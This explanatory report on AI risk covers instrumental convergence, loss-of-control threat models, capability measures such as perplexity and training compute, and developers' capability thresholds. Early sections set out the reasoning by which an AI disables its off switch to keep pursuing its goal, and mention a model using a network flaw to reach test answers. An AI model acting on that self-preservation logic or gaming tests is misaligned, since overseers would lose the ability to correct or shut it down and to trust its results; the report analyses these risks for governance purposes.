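*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, such as staying switched on, keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring resources. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it needs to stay on even though it has no fear of death.

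A little arithmetic makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing. If it keeps running, it succeeds with probability *p*. There is a probability *s* that someone will switch it off first. It could disable the switch, at a cost *c* in time and effort. Its expected scores are:

- leave the switch alone: *p*(1 − *s*)
- disable the switch: *p* − *c*

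Disabling the switch gives the higher score whenever *c* is less than *ps*. If *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.1, this is true for any *c* below 0.09. The calculation has no term for fear, pride or a wish to live. It does assume that the robot considers the switch, can disable it, and always takes the option with the highest score, and these assumptions may not hold for a real system.

Kaplan's objection to the idea that machines will spontaneously "grow their own goals" does not answer this argument, because the owner supplied the goal of fetching coffee. Russell also wants machines with no purposes of their own, but he thinks engineers still have to achieve this, while Kaplan takes it for granted. In Scientific American, Russell proposed as a design principle that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and warned that building such a machine would be far from easy.

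Engineering offers one justification for talking about a machine's goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits Norbert Wiener with explaining purposes through feedback and control. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a setting and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. It has a goal in the sense that it corrects departures from the set temperature, though nobody thinks it feels the cold.

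The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more general answer, the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and asking what would be rational for it. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its circuits, but can assume that it "wants" to win and "knows" where the pieces are, and so expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett held that the success of such predictions is all there is to having beliefs and desires, for people as well as machines. Searle thought this sort of view absurd. He complained that if thermostats have beliefs, minds are everywhere, and we have lost what we wanted to explain.

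An assessor can use Dennett's method of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, without accepting his philosophy. The method adds nothing for a thermostat, whose behaviour we can already predict from its wiring diagram, but it can predict a chess computer's moves when nobody could work them out from the circuits in time. Saying that the computer "wants" something is then shorthand for a pattern in its behaviour, and is useful only to the extent that it yields accurate predictions.

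### Playing a part

This method is hard to apply to language models because it is natural to read some of their output as reports of feelings, such as a chatbot's statement that it is afraid of being switched off.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described such statements another way. A developer's instructions give the model a role, usually that of a helpful assistant, and the model produces what such a character would plausibly say. Human writing has many characters who plead for their lives, including fictional computers, so a model can play one without wanting to survive.

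"Role Play with Large Language Models" uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user asks for the final answer again from the same point in the game, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. The paper suggests thinking of the model as maintaining a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

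This account gives good reason to distrust what a chatbot says about its inner life, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the chatbot does. Shanahan and his colleagues point out that if a model playing a threatened character can send emails or move money, the consequences are the same as if the threat were sincere. It is less clear how well the account fits models that developers have trained further by rewarding them for completing tasks, since that training may give their behaviour a steadier direction than a role in a conversation would.

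### Which dangers need a mind

According to the objection, a system that only simulates decisions lacks consciousness, understanding, goals of its own and free will. How reassuring this is depends on which of these a given route to catastrophe requires. In the table, "understanding" means the kind that the man in Searle's Chinese room lacks.

| Route to harm | Consciousness | Understanding | Own goals | Free will | What the route does require |
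|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No | No | No | No | Useful skill, and a person who means harm |
| Accident | No | No | No | No | Influence over something important, and an error that nobody corrects in time |
| Loss of control | No | No, but it needs accurate predictions | Partly: behaviour that keeps steering towards a result | No | Skill, access and weak oversight |
| Gradual handover of decisions | No | No | No | No | People who find it easier or cheaper to defer to the system |

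Misuse is the simplest case, and Searle conceded it. Accidents are a bigger problem for his side than they seem to notice. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarizes Searle's view that computers have no will and so endanger us only if people misuse them, as we can misuse other tools, from fires to nuclear reactions. But fires and reactors have no will either, and fires spread and reactors melt down even when nobody means any harm.

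Handing decisions over to a machine requires even less of it. In his Hedgehog Review essay, Ned O'Gorman accepts that computers have no psychological life but isn't reassured, because people already behave as though computers believe and desire things. A manager who thinks the software understands the business may stop checking its recommendations. Searle's argument helps here, because someone who takes it seriously has a reason to keep checking. But people may also stop checking because it is cheaper or more convenient, whatever they believe about minds.

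Loss of control is the only route to catastrophe where the objection might matter. If Searle is right, a machine can't rebel out of resentment or ambition. The coffee robot remains possible, though, because it only needs to keep acting in ways that bring about a result, even when people try to stop it.

### What the objection gets right

Sceptics' best argument is against the step from goal-like behaviour to lasting plans, and it doesn't depend on consciousness. The coffee calculation describes a *utility maximiser*, a system that scores every possible outcome and always acts to get the highest expected score. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that a system can tend towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to bring it about. It calls such systems *pseudo-agents* and argues that they can certainly exist, because perfect maximising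 takes more computation than is practical.

A pseudo-agent might book meetings very efficiently and never disable its off switch, even when doing so would help. So evidence that a system pursues a task doesn't yet show that it will protect itself, gather resources or hide a plan for months. Anyone who claims that it will should be able to point to behaviour such as returning to the goal after interruptions or carrying it from one session to the next. Russell wrote, in a line quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. That is defensible as a claim about machines that maximise consistently, but too sweeping if it covers every capable system that people might build.

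Pseudo-agents may still be dangerous. A system that acts on only one opportunity in a hundred may get thousands of opportunities. Developers also have commercial reasons to build systems that stick to long tasks.

The objection also gives people a reason to describe what a model did in an incident before assigning it a motive. "The model wanted to escape" suggests a motive that would reappear whenever the model had the chance. If the description is instead "the model used a network flaw to reach the test answers", the cause could still be an instruction, a reward during training or a part the model was playing. Those causes call for different remedies, so assigning a motive too early can misdirect the investigation.

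Finally, Kaplan is right, as Halpern was, that people must answer for what their programs do, but it can be hard to determine which people. Sparrow (2007) asked in *Killer Robots* who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. He considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, found none of these answers satisfactory, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

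A reader's comment under Kaplan's article describes how the same thing could happen in a government office. The engineers say they only built the system, the officials say they relied on a technical assessment, and the operators say they followed orders. An organisation can prevent some of this if, before it puts a system to use, it names a person to answer for the system and gives that person the authority to switch it off.

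## Choosing a general measure: human level, prediction loss or training compute

An assessor who accepts that ability can make a machine dangerous, whatever its internal workings, would want a single measure of ability and a threshold above which a system needs special care. Human performance is the oldest proposed threshold. Several laws instead set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked other developers to agree on limits based on how well a model predicts text. A single measure would make assessments quick and easy to compare, but it would be useful only if the systems above the threshold were the dangerous ones.

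### Human level and the intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason for caring about human level in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
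2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the argument as a rough formula, in which a system's rate of improvement equals the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. While people do the designing, that effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, each gain in its ability adds to the effort, which leads to further gains. Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence to argue that the result could be a system far more capable than we are, with goals that are not ours and a reason to resist correction. On this view, human level matters because people might lose the power to fix their mistakes soon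 after a machine passes it.

Similar thinking now appears in policy proposals. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. It argued that we may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what people want, if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in the US Congress to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

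The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument behind such proposals fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), they say the claim that machines will surpass us and escape our control relies on *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis needs only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. They argue that a machine with general intelligence could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, so we couldn't assume that its intelligence was compatible with every goal. If it had only instrumental intelligence, it might keep a foolish goal, but we would have no reason to expect it to surpass us in all areas.

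A defender of the argument can reply by using the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. Designing computer chips, predicting what people will do and finding flaws in software are all skills at reaching goals, and a machine with enough of them could be very hard to control even if it never questioned its purpose. Being able to question a goal also doesn't guarantee changing it. Plenty of people understand the case against eating meat and still eat it. Müller and Cannon are right that the argument is often stated too loosely, but a good deal of the danger remains despite their objection. They accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

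Anyone setting a limit on AI that is "smarter than people" has to specify whether "smarter" means skill alone or also wisdom about goals. A high score might be partly reassuring if it reflected both.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, attacks the idea of explosive growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). A simple equation shows what is in dispute. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems that do their own research, and suppose that ability grows at the rate

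d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*ᵐ

where *k* is a constant and *m* measures how strongly extra ability speeds up further progress. If *m* is exactly 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If *m* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, and growth soon explodes. If *m* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer, and progress continues but keeps slowing down.

Thorstad's reasons support a low *m*. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He cites economists who found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at its slowest step, such as building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish. And performance often rises much more slowly than the resources that go into it. He argues that Good's followers have not offered nearly enough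 evidence to overcome these points.

But chip density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept adding researchers, and a company can copy a capable AI system far faster than a country can train engineers. A short burst of rapid progress could also be dangerous even if it stopped well short of the level Good imagined.

There is now a little evidence from inside the industry. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, attributes the steep improvement in its models during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and that an "avalanche" of advances in basic training methods could conceivably come in 2027. He bases this on a sudden run of results in mathematics, and concedes that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Experiments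 are where Thorstad would expect a bottleneck. Pachocki's forecast deserves attention because he can see what the newest models do, but the advances he describes may not happen.

The human-level threshold has a problem whatever the value of *m*. In Good's argument, skill at AI research sets off the intelligence explosion. A machine could have that skill and still be bad at folding laundry or judging a poem, so even someone who accepts the argument has a reason to measure research ability directly. A person could also use a model to make a pathogen without an intelligence explosion.

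### Better than which people, at which tasks?

"Exceeds humans" is hard to apply as a general measure because AI abilities don't rise together. The same generation of systems that beat most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fairly describes AI as surpassing people "in domain after domain" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), so there may be no single point at which AI overtakes us.

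A law restricting any system that is better than people at one intellectual task would cover pocket calculators. If the law covered only systems that are better at everything, it would exempt one that could take down a power grid but still miscounted objects. Bostrom's definition, which requires performance far beyond people's in virtually all domains, avoids the first problem but comes close to the second, because a system's strongest abilities may be dangerous for years before its weakest catch up.

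Averaging scores across abilities doesn't solve this. If a human expert scores 100 on each of three abilities, a system that scores 140 for hacking, 130 for biology and 30 for spatial reasoning also averages 100. A second system might score 105 on all three. A limit just above human level would stop the second system and pass the first, which is the one that a security service would worry about. Changing the weights can reverse the result, but whoever chooses them needs a view about which abilities are dangerous.

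A human-level threshold also depends on which people the system is compared with. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare systems with skilled adults and rate performance separately from the range of tasks covered. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches at least the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. This scale is clearer than "human level" alone, but it still compares one system with one person. An attack on a country's hospitals would involve many copies of a system working against teams of defenders with their own software.

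Another option is to combine many tests into a single scale instead of comparing AI with people. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Roughly, its statistical model gives each AI system an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and predicts a higher score the further *C* lies above *D*. The method can compare an old system with a new one even if they took different tests, as long as other systems took overlapping sets of tests that link the two.

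AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could use an index of this kind to adjust how much computing power companies may use for research. The paper favors including some private tests, so that companies can't easily prepare for them, and perhaps focusing the index on risky abilities such as automating AI research. Schemes that rely on a single number tend to move in this direction, but an index that gives extra weight to risky abilities no longer measures general ability.

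### Prediction loss

Developers have a general measure of their own, which they watch while a model is still in training. *Pretraining* is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, and its product is a *base model*. To score it, developers give it text it has never seen, split into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *n* tokens, the average loss is

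*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

*L* is called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and *perplexity* is *e* raised to the power *L*. Lower values of either mean better predictions. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

The formula also gives an average probability that the model assigns to the correct token, *e* to the power −*L*. This is a geometric mean, so low probabilities pull it down sharply. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 0.9 and the next 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3, while the arithmetic mean is 0.5.

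On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexities, figures that companies normally keep secret, and proposed that developers use the measure to set common limits. The table converts his figures on the assumption that he used natural logarithms, the usual choice. If he used base 2, the probabilities would range from about 50% to 62%.

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Perplexity | Average probability per token |
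|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning | 2.48 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics | 2.14 | 47% |
| 0.70 | Start of the window where he expects further "transformative capabilities" | 2.01 | 50% |
| 0.68 | End of that window | 1.97 | 51% |

The small rise from 40% to 47% compounds over a passage. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3.3 million times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

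Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 window before anyone uses one. He also wants an initial limit that no developer would cross until people's ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He doesn't give a figure or a date for that limit. In its 30 November statement, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and says it should be used alongside other evaluations.

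The measure has real attractions. A developer can read it during training, before the model has done anything in the world. It also stays usable when ordinary tests do not: models had largely mastered the tests of GPT-3's day by the time of GPT-4, and there would be little point in giving GPT-3 today's. But Pachocki lists four difficulties himself:

- Developers train on different data and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
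- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle.

It is hard to say how big a drop in loss is when the floor is unknown. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.40, the same drop would remove less than a quarter.

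Leaving out later training is a more serious problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in that time. He concludes that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the base model was finished, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all the earlier progress. It would also give a company an incentive to keep its base model just short of the limit and put its effort into everything that follows.

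OpenAI scores its models on its own internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot held out of training. Private code is a sensible choice for OpenAI because a model can't have memorised it from the internet, but it is a worse choice for an industry standard. Pachocki accepts that skill at predicting code is a poor measure of the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. A rival's model might also do badly because it doesn't know OpenAI's programming habits. OpenAI would also have to trust others not to train on the code if it shared it for testing.

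Loss per token is also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently, because a model that uses longer tokens has to predict more at each step. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total loss of 225. Another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.05, for a total of 210. The second model has a higher loss per token but predicts the passage better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives a fairer comparison, with 0.225 for the first model and 0.210 for the second. According to thezvi, some readers worry that OpenAI's graph does not correct for a change in how text is divided into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

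Reactions to the proposal were mostly favourable. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on, in remarks that thezvi collected. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure whether it was the right measure for slowing AI down, but thought it was much better than computation alone because so much recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of test data.

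Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that Microsoft responded with a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, put "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. But Suleyman says that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The same article cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. They have a point, since a model that predicts text well will also predict the mistakes people commonly write. Anthropic had published no perplexity figures by the end of the month, and thezvi called on it to publish them or explain what it would use instead.

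Even with perfect data, perplexity would not show how an AI system compares with people, which is what OpenAI says the limits are for. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had volunteers predict the next token and found them consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3. That model was clearly not superintelligent, so no perplexity score usefully marks human level.

Prediction loss also has no level that marks danger. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. A falling loss is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't show whether the new ability is proving theorems or hacking into banks.

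### Training compute

Computation is easier to count. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single sum such as an addition or a multiplication. For a typical language model, a good estimate of the training total is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

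6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It is about a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the California and New York laws. To reach the state threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

The case for counting computation is that it predicts loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted their results with the equation

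*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*

Here *E* is the loss that no model can get below, and the other constants come from experiments. More weights and more text both lower the loss, with diminishing returns. Training compute is thus an imperfect stand-in for prediction loss, which is itself an imperfect stand-in for ability.

Better training methods are one reason that a given amount of compute doesn't correspond to a fixed level of capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ FLOP in about 27 months. Models below a fixed legal compute threshold therefore keep getting more capable.

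DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, competed with the leading American models of its day, though its training compute was about a third of the EU threshold. It uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company then used comparatively little extra computation to turn it into R1, a strong reasoning model.

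Reasoning poses a further problem for training compute as a measure, because much of the computation takes place after training. A model does about 2*N* operations for each token it writes, where *N* is its number of weights. With 400 billion weights, it uses 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 200 times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong. This extra computation is not included in the training total used in the law.

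Even within a single company, newer models no longer always use more training compute than older ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Researchers at Epoch saw this as a pause, caused partly by a chip shortage and partly by the discovery of more efficient ways to improve models, and expected compute to grow again with GPT-6.

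In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs. They favor compute because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

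Sara Hooker is more critical of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She thinks the thresholds governments have written will probably fail to reduce risk. If regulators use thresholds anyway, she recommends updating them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

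These positions are closer than they look. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, cites both papers and warns that a compute threshold may miss small harmful models while giving evaluators too many large harmless ones to assess. It concludes that compute is at best an initial filter. Wrongly including a harmless model wastes some money if models above the threshold are only tested, but is much harder to defend if they are banned. Missing a dangerous model is bad in either case, and Hooker's evidence suggests that this will happen more often as methods improve.

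The EU law allows for some of this. A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can also change the threshold. These powers help only if officials hear about the smaller models in time.

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose using a feature of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development, as the main trigger for regulation, instead of a number meant to identify dangerous models. A regulator would then examine how the whole company manages its risks, much as a banking supervisor examines a bank rather than licensing each loan.

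A rule aimed at companies has clear advantages. The same few companies build most of the leading models, and the rule still applies when one of them finds a way to train with less computation. It also covers dangers that arise before a product exists, such as thieves stealing a model's weights or a company relying on an untested model in its own research.

Several current and proposed rules already mix the two approaches.

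| Rule | Compute line | Test of the developer's size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None for the presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Aimed at large developers |
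| Amodei's testing proposal of 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |

Amodei's proposal, whose figures BestHub reports, would require independent testing before release only for models that met the compute condition and one of two financial conditions, revenue or spending. Including spending as an alternative is useful because a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it has sold anything. California's revenue test would exempt such a company from the heavier duties.

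A size test can cover too few actors, whereas a compute test set too low covers too many. It doesn't cover a small firm that takes a powerful model someone else has published, removes its safeguards and releases the result, or anyone who steals such a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suits the dangers of building the most advanced systems, but other rules are needed for the dangers of using them.

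Some recent proposals use time instead of ability or size. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which would give outsiders a chance to study it first. The project acknowledges that such measures are imperfect proxies for risk. In the November sequel to his essay on pacing AI, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to build its successors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also says he prefers capability thresholds, set by a qualified government agency, to caps on computing power. The agency could block a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

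## Writing a capability threshold

The agency that Amodei has in mind would have to specify which abilities require a halt, and at what level. Developers have been writing such thresholds since 2023, and most of the thresholds take the same form: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if Y isn't ready, the developer delays release or further training until it is. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls these promises *if-then commitments* in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

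The idea developed over a few months in 2023. In May, Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether to continue training or release the model. METR proposed that companies write down in advance what they would do in response to the results, in what it called a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic published the first one in September. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

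### Six decisions, with an example

Whoever writes a threshold has to make six decisions:

1. Choose a harm scenario.
2. Name the actor who would bring it about.
3. Find the step that now stops that actor.
4. State the ability that would remove the obstacle.
5. Choose a test result that signals the ability.
6. Attach the safeguard.

For biological weapons, which are also part of Karnofsky's example, the harm might be a deliberate outbreak of a known disease that kills thousands of people. The choice of actor matters because a state weapons programme already employs experts and may gain little from a chatbot's advice. The writer might instead pick a small group with ordinary funds and one member who has a biology degree.

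The next step is to work out why such groups almost never succeed. Perhaps they can learn roughly what to do from published sources, but laboratory work goes wrong in ways that textbooks don't cover, and they have no expert they can safely ask. In that case, an AI would be dangerous if it could stand in for that expert. Karnofsky's version of the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively to the point where the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

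If the writer has misjudged the obstacle, the threshold will be in the wrong place. If the group's main difficulty is getting restricted materials, for example, better laboratory advice would change little, and the most useful safeguard might be a check by the supplier.

Nobody can run the real experiment, so the writer of a threshold needs a substitute test. One option is a set of questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, with practising specialists' scores for comparison. Another is a trial in which novices attempt harmless work with and without the model. The writer should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to dispute it afterwards. The mark should also be somewhat below the dangerous level, to leave time to build safeguards.

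Karnofsky requires two safeguards. The developer may release the model only in a way that reliably prevents a determined attacker from getting the advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. Storage must be secure because anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse. If the developer can't manage both safeguards, it shouldn't deploy the model or even store it. This probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear, since the developer has little reason to finish a model it shouldn't store.

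### What the companies have written

OpenAI's current thresholds date from April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
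- *Severe*: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Three kinds of ability met the criteria, and OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. The *High* threshold is for abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". The *Critical* threshold is for abilities that bring a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector", which is a route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

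| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
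| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

"Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done using 2021 tools. Fixing the year is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, small increases in help could add up to a large one without any single increase looking dangerous.

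At the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model and suitable security during development. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

The self-improvement threshold shows how hard it is to choose a signal. OpenAI offers two signs that a model has reached Critical: a research agent better than any human scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second, which OpenAI labels a lagging indicator, is much easier to recognise, but nobody can confirm it until the acceleration that the threshold was meant to catch has been going on for months.

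Anthropic set similar thresholds. In its May 2025 policy, the first weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The next was the ability to substantially boost the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause in some circumstances, but it still treats help with known weapons separately from help with new ones.

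Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the weapons threshold if it helps actors with low to medium resources in a way that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on likelihood as well as severity, so a tester has to consider how many people might try and how often they would succeed. OpenAI's novice threshold depends only on how much the model helps a novice.

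Google DeepMind and OpenAI use the name "Critical" for different levels, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Google DeepMind's "Critical" level for weapons corresponds roughly to OpenAI's "High", because both cover models that give weak actors the means to do what stronger ones already can. A headline that a model has reached a critical level could therefore describe two quite different situations.

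### Whether OpenAI has replaced its framework

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) promised to "evolve" the company's Preparedness Framework to fit future models and the settings in which they operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November, so the April 2025 thresholds still seem to be in force.

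Two other OpenAI documents do not replace the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 before the announcement, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI says in it that it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes early guidelines for structured safety documents. OpenAI said there that it was still working on a framework to codify them.

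The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity and that the safeguards were good enough for release under the existing framework. The post's link to that framework leads to the 2025 announcement. OpenAI released the model two days after the post, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

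OpenAI therefore made its first decision at the highest level under a document that had left the safeguards for that level to be worked out later. Its posts describe some safeguards that it did work out, including stronger isolation of the computers that run the model, monitoring that can stop an unauthorised action, and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

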